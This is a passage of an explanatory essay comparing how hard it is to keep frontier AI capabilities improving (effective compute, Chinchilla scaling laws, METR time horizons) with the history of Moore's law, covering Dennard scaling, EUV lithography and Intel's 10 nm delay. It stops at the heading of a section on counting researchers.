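# How hard it is to keep frontier AI capabilities improving, compared with the history of Moore's law

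## What it takes to keep AI capabilities rising

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new ones several times a year. Each generation has tended to need more computing power and bigger clusters of chips than the last, as well as new training data and research ideas. The question is whether the difficulty of each step is evidence that progress will slow.

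A step in AI progress can be hard because it takes a great deal of money, hardware or research time, or because it takes longer to arrive than the steps before it. A step that needs more resources can still arrive on time if somebody supplies them. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doublings became more and more expensive but continued for decades. Knowing that a new model needs ten times the computing power of the last one is therefore not enough to tell whether it will arrive late. That also depends on how fast the supply of computing power is growing.

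### The terms

Training a frontier model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training pushes the model towards those that scored well. Inference means running the trained model, including any computation it uses to reason before it answers. Pretraining used to take most of the computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop past human level, says that over the last year the later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining.

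Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods reach a fixed level of performance with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A developer who uses ten times the operations, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

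### Where the growth comes from

Growth in effective compute is the product of three factors, each of which Genewein and colleagues estimate. Hardware performance per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Together these account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. Algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year. The product of all three factors is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

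Hardware, the part of AI scaling that most resembles Moore's law, contributes the least to that growth in effective compute. It supplies about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up. Spending supplies a little under two fifths, and better methods supply the rest. If spending stopped growing but hardware and methods kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

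The figure for methods is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues base their threefold rate partly on how quickly researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, on the image-recognition test ImageNet. One of the studies they cite found that this compute halved every sixteen months, an improvement of only about 1.7 times a year. They also cite a newer estimate, for current models, of about 6 times a year. Effective compute would grow about sixfold a year at the lower rate and more than twentyfold at the higher one.

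### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted this formula to the results:

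loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. The second and third terms together make up the reducible loss.

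To test their conclusions, the team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.08 and its data penalty is 0.16, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (two to run the model forwards and four to work out the corrections), so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla.

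Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute, even with the best split between a larger model and more data. Under that split, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Raising these to the powers in the formula shows that both penalties shrink as C^-0.154, so halving them means multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.154).

That number is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula, obtaining exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed, and rounding one exponent for publication had added to the error. The refit implies that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla itself and supported by the team's other two methods.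 The original constants imply about 70. With the refitted constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

How long that takes depends on the supply of compute:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Years, if compute grows 5 times a year | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Years, if compute grows 4 times a year | 3.3 | 2.8 |
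| Years, if the budget is fixed and hardware doubles every two years | 13.0 | 11.2 |

Each row requires the same increase in compute, so whether the halving takes three years or thirteen depends on how fast the inputs grow. A second halving multiplies the compute needed by another 49 to 91, so two halvings take thousands of times the original compute. Yet as long as compute keeps growing by the same factor every year, the second halving takes no longer than the first. Progress can therefore stay steady despite diminishing returns to compute, but not once the inputs stop growing exponentially.

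*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts poorly when extrapolated from small runs to large ones, and does worse as the gap in compute widens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the balance of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers often deliberately train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run.

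More important, the formula predicts loss rather than capability. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was trained with the same compute budget as Chinchilla but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. The formula puts Gopher's loss only about 3% above Chinchilla's, and the refit makes the gap about 1%. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in college physics (46% against 34%) but worse in college mathematics (32% against 37%). Nobody could have predicted these differences from the loss. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out what RL adds afterwards and the effect of extra reasoning at inference.

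### Keeping the next step affordable

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds an argument on this dependence on supply. Lu reads the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute": the work that the model's mathematics implies, counted as if every part of the model ran at full precision with nothing skipped. What developers pay for is physical, namely power over a period of time. The link between the two is efficiency:

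energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here covers the chips, lower-precision numbers, architectures that activate only part of the model at a time, and software that keeps the chips busy. Improving any of these makes it cheaper to move along the scaling law without changing the law itself.

If a developer has a fixed yearly power budget and efficiency never improves, its total compute grows by the same amount each year, and accumulating 91 times the first year's amount takes about 90 years. By Lu's equation, this falls to about ten years if efficiency doubles every two years, and to between seven and eight if it doubles every sixteen months. (The table gives thirteen years for the two-year doubling because it counts the compute available in a single year, whereas Lu adds up all the years.) This is why Lu concludes that scaling cannot continue without repeated doublings of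 efficiency.

Lu compares this to Moore's law, which he treats as a shared expectation around which an industry organised its investment. The comparison is looser than it sounds, and Lu concedes that AI has no single agreed rate of improvement. His examples include the sixteen-month figure for ImageNet and a 280-fold fall, over about two years, in the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, meaning the price halved about four times a year. Lu notes that the two are not directly comparable, since the first concerns training and the second the price of inference.

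This is one author's argument, with no new measurements, and its illustrations exaggerate the problem. Lu's chart assumes that reducible loss falls as compute to the power -0.063. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 60,000 times the compute, or nearly thirty years at a doubling every two years. The Chinchilla constants give a steeper exponent, -0.154, for a formula of the same shape. *The Race to Efficiency*, an earlier version (Lu, 2025), used -0.048 and omitted the irreducible loss, which gave a factor of 3,000 for cutting the loss by about a third.

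These corrections don't change the direction of Lu's argument, but it assumes a constant physical budget. Over the last decade that budget has grown substantially, and spending has contributed more than twice as much to the growth of compute as hardware improvements have. Efficiency doublings become strictly necessary only once spending levels off, and the need for them is no reason to expect them.

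### The recent pace

Since loss is a poor measure of what models can do, most discussion of the pace of AI progress relies on two other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

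METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, uses METR's revised data to put the doubling time for models of 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The essay adds that the ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Its author expected the faster pace to fade in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute and its compute could no longer grow faster than the total.

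METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The same article gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months. Earlier that month, METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

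By these measures, the steps have been costly but not late. Both measures have serious weaknesses, which limits how much this shows.

The gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify. METR's November tests support this caution. Newsroom America reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

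Estimates of long horizons are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set contains few very long tasks and that the human time for many of these is a guess. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that collecting better data, with two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

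A given rise in these measures may also not always represent the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the flat range, a modest improvement in a model would greatly lengthen its time horizon. The horizons of early 2026 are well beyond that range, so this cannot explain the latest rises. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that benchmark scores can rank models but the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning, an objection that also applies to the ECI. If that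 is right, an index that rises twice as fast may not mean that the underlying ability is improving twice as fast.

The sharpest criticism comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research and finds that models manage much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. That growth figure covers only four months at one company, and messy office tasks differ from the ones METR uses. Still, the evidence comes from actual work, and it is consistent with METR's tests of judgment. The trend is good evidence that progress has kept pace on tasks with checkable answers, but the pace is much less certain for the rest of what people want from AI.

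### The obstacles

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop AI's progress past human level. Most of them already affect current models. They consider how much each one matters to be an open research question.

- The data wall. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. Synthetic data, simulations and RL may fill the gap.
- Resource demand. Investment, chips, energy and building sites may not keep up with what scaling needs. Inside a large cluster, moving data between chips can also come to take more time than the arithmetic.
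- An insufficient paradigm. Large pretrained neural networks, even with all the stages that developers have added since, may be unable to reach human-level general ability. In that case more of the same inputs would not buy the next step at any price.
- Harder research. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more people or larger experiments. AI systems that do research could offset this.
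- The abstraction barrier. Models learn mostly from human concepts and may be poor at forming new ones from raw observation.
- The evaluation problem. Improvement depends on fast, reliable scores, and nobody yet knows how to produce them for general ability above the human level.
- Deliberate slowdown. Accidents, misuse or a public backlash may lead governments or developers to hold back, although competition between companies and between countries pushes the other way.

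## How chipmakers kept Moore's law going, generation by generation

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on its gate controls whether current can flow from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain) through a thin strip of silicon (the channel). Chipmakers produce billions of transistors at once by photolithography. They shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, etch the pattern into the surface, and repeat this with dozens of masks until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. For decades, the cost of processing a wafer rose much more slowly than the number of transistors on it, so finer patterns made each transistor cheaper.

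### What Moore claimed

Moore's law began as a claim about cost by Gordon Moore, head of research at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore (1965) observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the whole chip. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

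Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips grew about 65,000-fold. Moore, by then at Intel, broke down this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the surface. The newest memory designs had little wasted space left, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by 1980. Larger chips and finer lines alone had given a factor of 640 in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, which is close to his forecast.

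So the largest source of growth was nearly exhausted after the first decade, and the trend continued at a slower rate. Moore predicted the new rate correctly, though partly for the wrong reason. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that his forecast relied on a type of memory chip that Intel was still developing, and that the chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Growth slowed at once instead of over five years as Moore had forecast, and the chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than he had predicted.

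Mollick argues that Moore's law is a series of different laws under one name. Moore plotted only chips that came close to the limit of what factories could make, and left 1965 to 1968 empty because no product came close enough. In the 1970s the law became a rule about memory chips, and later people also applied it to processors and their speed. In a sample of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick found that density doubled every 26 months.

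The popular version, in which performance doubles every 18 months, comes from Moore's colleague David House, who added the effect of faster clocks to the growth in transistors. (A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second.) Intel's *Press Kit* gives a third version, in which the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost". Transistor counts, speed and price are separate quantities, but they improved together for about thirty years, so few people needed to distinguish them.

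### Why smaller transistors were also faster

The reason they improved together was a set of rules from IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and also its voltage, by the same factor k. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, so it works as before. Its delay falls by k, which means the clock can run k times faster. The power it uses for switching is:

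power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance, the charge the gate holds per volt, falls by a factor of k. Voltage squared falls by k² and frequency rises by k, so power per transistor falls by k². Each transistor's area also falls by k², so power per square millimetre stays constant. With k at about 1.4, one generation gave chipmakers twice as many transistors in the same area, running 40% faster and producing no more heat.

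*A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes how Dennard's scaling rules became a roadmap for the industry. New generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and later about every two.

Chipmakers could not keep lowering the supply voltage as they shrank transistors. A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage, and the supply has to stay well above that. Below the threshold, some current still flows. At room temperature it falls at best by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts, and in real transistors for every 80 to 100. This rate depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller does not improve it. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt makes a switched-off transistor leak roughly ten times as much. By the early 2000s leakage had become a sizeable part of a chip's total power, so chipmakers could not lower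 the threshold much further, and the supply voltage levelled off near one volt.

The gate insulator had also become too thin. At the 90 nm generation it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five atoms, so electrons tunnelled through it.

Specialists had expected this. Dennard's team mentioned the threshold problem in 1974, and in 1995 Dennard and two colleagues predicted that leakage would stay manageable until about 2004.

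If engineers shrink a transistor by a factor of k at constant voltage and run it as fast as it will go, power density rises by a factor of k³, according to the University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *CMOS VLSI Design*. In a normal generation, every square millimetre would produce 2.7 times as much heat.

Intel ran into this limit with the Pentium 4, which it had designed for very high clock speeds and once expected to reach 10 GHz. The 90 nm version of 2004 reached 3.8 GHz, and its faster models gave off more than 100 watts of heat. In May 2004 Intel cancelled the planned successor, Tejas, and turned to chips with two slower processors, or cores. Its first dual-core Pentiums went on sale in 2005. Two cores can do twice the work of one, but only if programmers can split the task between them.

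Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, fitted trends to standard processor tests from 1998 to 2023. The time to finish a single task fell more slowly after about 2005, but throughput, the number of tasks a chip completes in a given time, kept improving at its earlier pace until about 2015. Coyle and Hampton chose both break points in advance, so their results are weak evidence for the exact years, but the ten-year gap between the two slowdowns fits chipmakers' switch to multiple cores.

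The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard's rules, because the heat would have melted the chips. This argument holds for the decades when clock speeds were rising. After the rules failed, transistor counts kept rising because designers held clock speeds nearly level and switched off unused parts of the chip.

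### New materials and new shapes

A process node is one generation of chip-manufacturing technology. Its name used to describe a real dimension but is now only a label. In a "3 nm" process, neighbouring gates are 45 to 50 nanometres apart. Since about 2000, most new nodes have needed some change beyond making everything smaller.

| Year | Processor | Process | Transistors | New in the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
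| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 10,000 nm | 2,300 | |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 3,000 nm | 29,000 | |
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 1,500 nm | 275,000 | |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 800 nm | 3.1 million | |
| 2002 | Pentium 4 (Northwood) | 130 nm | 55 million | Copper wiring |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 (Prescott) | 90 nm | 125 million | Strained silicon |
| 2007 | Core 2 (Penryn) | 45 nm | 410 million | High-k metal gate |
| 2012 | Core i7 (Ivy Bridge) | 22 nm | 1.4 billion | FinFET |
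| 2018 | Apple A12 | 7 nm | 6.9 billion | Heavier multiple patterning |
| 2020 | Apple M1 | 5 nm | 16 billion | Extreme ultraviolet light |
| 2023 | Apple M3 | 3 nm | 25 billion | More layers in extreme ultraviolet |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other companies, made the three Apple processors. From the 4004 to Prescott, the transistor count doubled about every 2.1 years, and from Prescott to the M3 about every 2.5 years. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in size and purpose, and the Apple ones include a graphics processor.

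**Wiring** became a problem in the 1990s. When engineers halve the width and thickness of a wire, its resistance per millimetre quadruples and signals slow down. Copper has nearly 40% less resistance than the aluminium chipmakers were using, but copper atoms drift into silicon and ruin transistors, and copper is very hard to etch. In 1997, IBM announced a process that avoided both problems. It cut trenches into the insulator, lined them with a barrier metal, filled them with copper by electroplating and polished off the excess. Intel adopted copper at 130 nm.

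At 90 nm, voltage and insulator thickness were both near their limits, so Intel got more current from the same transistor by distorting the silicon crystal. In one type of transistor, a film over the top stretches the channel. In the other, pockets of silicon-germanium, whose atoms sit further apart than silicon's, squeeze the channel from both ends. Charge moves more easily through silicon under **strain**, and Intel reported 10 to 25% more current.

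Chipmakers needed a new material for the leaking insulator. The gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant (also written k, but unrelated to Dennard's shrink factor) divided by its thickness. Silicon dioxide has a constant of about 4 and hafnium-based insulators about 20, so a hafnium-based layer can be several times thicker without weakening the gate's control. Far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer. The existing silicon gates worked badly with hafnium-based insulators, so Intel replaced them with metal ones. The resulting **high-k metal gate** went into production at 45 nm in 2007 and cut gate leakage more than tenfold.

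Current was also leaking underneath the channel. As the source and drain came closer together, the drain's electric field reached beneath the gate and pulled current through silicon that the gate could not control. Chipmakers reduced this leakage by standing the channel on its edge as a thin fin and wrapping the gate around three of its sides. A group at Berkeley had built such transistors, called **FinFETs**, in the late 1990s. Intel put them into production at 22 nm and said they used less than half the power of its previous transistors at the same performance.

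By the 2 nm class, a gate on three sides of the channel no longer controlled it well enough. In a **gate-all-around** transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. Samsung introduced these transistors in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025.

Intel combined them with **backside power**. Power lines and signal wires had always shared the space above the transistors. Intel now runs the power lines under the transistors, on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. TSMC planned to follow with its A16 process in the second half of 2026.

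Bohr, an Intel engineer, had expected something like this. In a passage that the chip company Rambus quotes, he conceded that Dennard's simple rules were no longer sufficient, and pointed to strained silicon, new insulators, metal gates and multi-gate transistors as replacements. These restored only part of what the rules used to deliver. *Defying Moore*, an article about AI chips on older nodes, estimates that between 12 nm and 3 nm, the area of a transistor fell about sevenfold, but its power fell only 2.3-fold. A 3 nm chip with all its transistors busy would therefore produce about three times as much heat per square millimetre as a 12 nm chip.

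### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Light itself limits how fine a pattern can be. The narrowest lines that a lithography machine can print, with gaps of equal width, are:

line width = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Chipmakers had moved to shorter wavelengths several times, and by the early 2000s they were using 193 nanometres. Companies spent years on the expected next step, 157 nanometres, but dropped it because they found that putting water between the lens and the wafer raised the aperture to as much as 1.35. At that aperture, the formula gives a minimum of about 36 nanometres, and factories could reach about 40.

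Chipmakers turned to multiple patterning to print finer features with the same wavelength of light. In one common version, they print a set of lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original lines. Two strips of film remain for every line, so the pattern is twice as dense. Repeating the process makes it four times as dense. Each round adds steps, cost and chances of misalignment.

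Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and one exposure with it can replace several. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images made with EUV in 1986, to a sceptical audience. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are made of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Each mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors.

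The light source therefore has to be extremely bright, and developing one took longer than anything else. In the design that finally worked, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum chamber. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV.

In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium that spent about $250 million on EUV research at American national laboratories, hoping for production machines by the mid-2000s. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006. In 2012 light sources still produced a few tens of watts at most, but volume production needed about 250. That year Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and promised it about €1.4 billion for research. ASML bought its main supplier of light sources in 2013 and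 showed a 250-watt source in 2017. Samsung began volume production with EUV in 2018, and TSMC began in 2019.

EUV was thus more than ten years late, and it came into general use 33 years after Kinoshita's images. Density kept rising in the meantime because chipmakers used water immersion and multiple patterning, which were more awkward and more expensive per layer than EUV was supposed to be, but were ready. Although everybody was counting on EUV, its lateness did not delay the trend by as much.

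The next version of the machine has larger mirrors and an aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which lets it print lines about 8 nanometres wide. In 2024, Intel became the first chipmaker to assemble one at its own site. Each costs roughly €350 million, about twice the price of a standard EUV machine.

### Keeping hundreds of companies in step

A chipmaker can't move to a new node alone, because it needs lithography machines, masks, chemicals and measuring instruments from other firms. Those firms have to start work many years ahead, before they have any orders. They also need to finish at about the same time, since a supplier that is early has no customers yet and one that is late delays everyone else.

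The American industry association published a shared roadmap in the early 1990s, which became international at the end of the decade. Its tables listed the line width, insulator thickness and other values that the trend would require in each year, up to about fifteen years ahead. The editors coloured each entry to show whether manufacturers had a solution in hand, knew of one, or had none. Red meant there was no known solution, and engineers called the red region of the tables the "red brick wall". Suppliers and university groups could see from a red entry that the whole industry would soon pay for a solution to that problem.

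This is the usual sense in which Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick puts more weight on competition. Until the late 1970s, companies made many kinds of chip in many different ways. Then they settled on a few standard processes and products, above all memory chips, and foreign competitors entered the market. Mollick argues that this competition played a critical part in keeping up the pace. Each company expected its rivals to meet the roadmap's dates, so it had a reason to try to finish earlier.

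Shared expectations had limits, though. The roadmap's 2001 edition also projected that clock speeds would pass 11 GHz by 2010, but they stopped at around 4 GHz, even though companies had the same plan, suppliers and money for faster clocks as for denser chips. Coordination helped the industry reach targets for which an engineering solution existed, but there was no way to reach the projected clock speeds at a power level customers would accept.

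Within Intel, a schedule called tick-tock served a similar purpose from about 2006. In a "tick" year, the company moved an existing processor design to a new node with few other changes. In the following "tock" year, it introduced a new design on the same node, which it now knew how to run. If a chip failed, engineers knew whether to look for the fault in the factory or in the design. The schedule also gave customers a better processor every year, although new nodes came only every two years.

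### Intel's 10 nm delay

Tick-tock broke down in the mid-2010s. Intel's 14 nm process arrived in 2014, about a year late. Its 10 nm process was due around 2016, but in 2015 Intel moved the date to the second half of 2017. In 2018 it shipped a small number of 10 nm laptop chips with the graphics section disabled, and it didn't ship 10 nm chips in volume until 2019.

Intel had tried to do too much in one step. A new node normally about doubles transistor density, but Intel aimed to multiply it by 2.7. EUV machines were not ready, so it had to print everything with 193-nanometre light. Intel put its closest wires 36 nanometres apart, which required quadruple patterning. It also introduced cobalt in some of the wiring and moved electrical contacts directly above the gates. With so many new steps, too few chips on each wafer worked. Bob Swan, who became chief executive during the delay, later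 said the company had set a more aggressive goal just as the work was getting harder.

TSMC set a slightly less ambitious target for its 7 nm process. The closest wires were 40 nanometres apart, just far enough apart for the simpler double patterning, and the density was close to that of Intel's 10 nm. TSMC was producing 7 nm chips in volume in 2018 and reached 5 nm in 2020.

Intel planned to increase density by a factor of 2.7 in two years, which would have meant doubling it every 1.4 years. The increase took five years, so density doubled every 3.5 years instead. Meanwhile, the industry's leading edge kept advancing at TSMC. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, moved its designs to TSMC's 7 nm process and took market share from Intel, and Apple began replacing Intel processors in its computers in 2020.

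Fewer companies can now keep the industry advancing when one chipmaker falls behind. Around 2001, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries, one of the last, gave up on 7 nm in 2018, leaving TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A leading-edge factory can cost $20 billion, and each doubling also takes more researchers than it used to. TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a five-year delay there would hold back the whole industry, which Intel's delay did not.

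### Predictions that Moore's law was about to end

People have been forecasting the end of Moore's law for most of its history. Mollick describes an early case in which the industry expected photolithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed expensive alternatives. Ordinary improvements kept photolithography useful, and every advanced chip still depends on it.

In 1999 Paul Packan, an Intel engineer, wrote in *Science* that the industry knew of no way past several approaching limits, including the thickness of the gate insulator. The insulator did stop getting thinner a few years later, and a hafnium-based material replaced it in 2007.

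The last edition of the shared roadmap, published in 2016, forecast that shrinking transistors would no longer be worth the cost after 2021. This has held up fairly well: gates have barely become shorter since, and chipmakers increase density by changing the transistor's shape and rearranging the wires around it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in 2022, but he was talking about the rising price of wafers, which concerns a different version of the law from the one about transistor counts.

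Most of these forecasts identified a real limit. The ones that failed did so because they treated the limit of one method as the limit of the trend. Steady growth over decades can come from a series of technologies that each improve quickly and then level off, if the next is ready in time. The chips of the 1970s already followed this pattern. Mollick counts at least eleven families of circuit design in use then, nearly all of which had a flaw that ruled them out beyond some level of complexity. One family, the MOS transistors that Dennard studied, had no such flaw and took over.

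This pattern gives some reason to doubt any forecast that a single obstacle will end progress, but it does not guarantee that a replacement will be found when a technology levels off. Clock speed also depended on a technology that levelled off, and nothing has replaced it in twenty years. Chipmakers could raise density by choosing among many materials, shapes and printing methods, but the leakage that ended the growth in clock speed affects every conventional transistor, whatever its shape or material, because it comes from the way heat spreads the energies of electrons.

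The newest forecasts are of limits arriving around the end of this decade, and an article in the magazine Asterisk gives two. One is a 2015 estimate that random heat motion will make transistors unreliable once their gates are 4 to 5 nanometres long, which the article predicted would happen by 2030. That limit looks further away than 2030, since gates in current chips are still more than 10 nanometres long and are hardly getting shorter. The other forecast comes from Paolo Gargini, who chairs the present roadmap and expects photolithography to reach its limits around 2029. His date is harder to dismiss, although photolithography has kept improving past such dates before.

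### Where things stand in 2026

Transistor density is still rising, but much more slowly than Moore's law requires. By TSMC's own figures for a typical chip, which mixes processing circuits with memory, density rose about 1.3 times from 5 nm to 3 nm and about 1.15 times from 3 nm to 2 nm. Together, these gains raised density about 1.5 times between 2020 and the end of 2025, while doubling every two years would have raised it more than six times. The density of processing circuits alone rose more, but memory cells lowered the average because they hardly shrank between 5 nm and the main version of 3 nm. Companies that want many more transistors now make larger chips or join several in one package, as they do for AI accelerators.

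Clock speeds rose from about 5 MHz in the first IBM PC in 1981 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a factor of about 760. Since then the fastest desktop processors have reached about 6 GHz in short bursts, a gain of about 60% in two decades.

Estimates of the cost per transistor differ. Asterisk uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, in which the cost stopped falling at 28 nm in 2011 and then rose, returning to about its 2005 level at 3 nm. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost halved between 12 nm and 3 nm, but fell only 4% in the last step, from 5 nm to 3 nm. Chip manufacturers do not publish their prices, so both sets of figures depend on assumptions about wafer prices and about how many chips on a wafer work. The second set is also inconsistent, because multiplying its wafer price by its transistor area gives a fall of 63% from 12 nm to 3 nm, not 50%. By both sets of estimates,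 a new node no longer makes transistors much cheaper, and falling cost was the point of Moore's original article.

Computing has nevertheless kept getting cheaper. Coyle and Hampton include graphics processors and cloud services, and find that its cost fell rapidly until the mid-2010s and more slowly since. Grace (2017) was more pessimistic, finding that a tenfold fall in price had taken about four years and now seemed to take about twelve. Grace called this tentative because the data conflicted and the older and newer trends used different measures. Genewein and colleagues use a rate of 1.5-fold hardware improvement per year, which is equivalent to a tenfold fall in price about every six years. Cheaper transistors can explain little of that improvement at recent nodes, so most of it has to come from designing chips for particular kinds of work.

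## How much research effort Moore's law required

Chipmakers kept transistor counts doubling by replacing one technology after another, and paid for more and more research to do it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The study grew out of a dispute among economists. Paul Romer's 1990 model implied that a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and that doubling their number would double the growth rate. In the mid-1990s Charles Jones, later a co-author of the 2020 study, objected that research had expanded enormously while growth had stayed about the same. Others replied that total research might have grown because the economy kept adding new products, while the research behind each product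 had not. To test that reply, Bloom and colleagues needed individual products with long records of improvement, and the microprocessor has one of the steadiest.

### Counting the researchers

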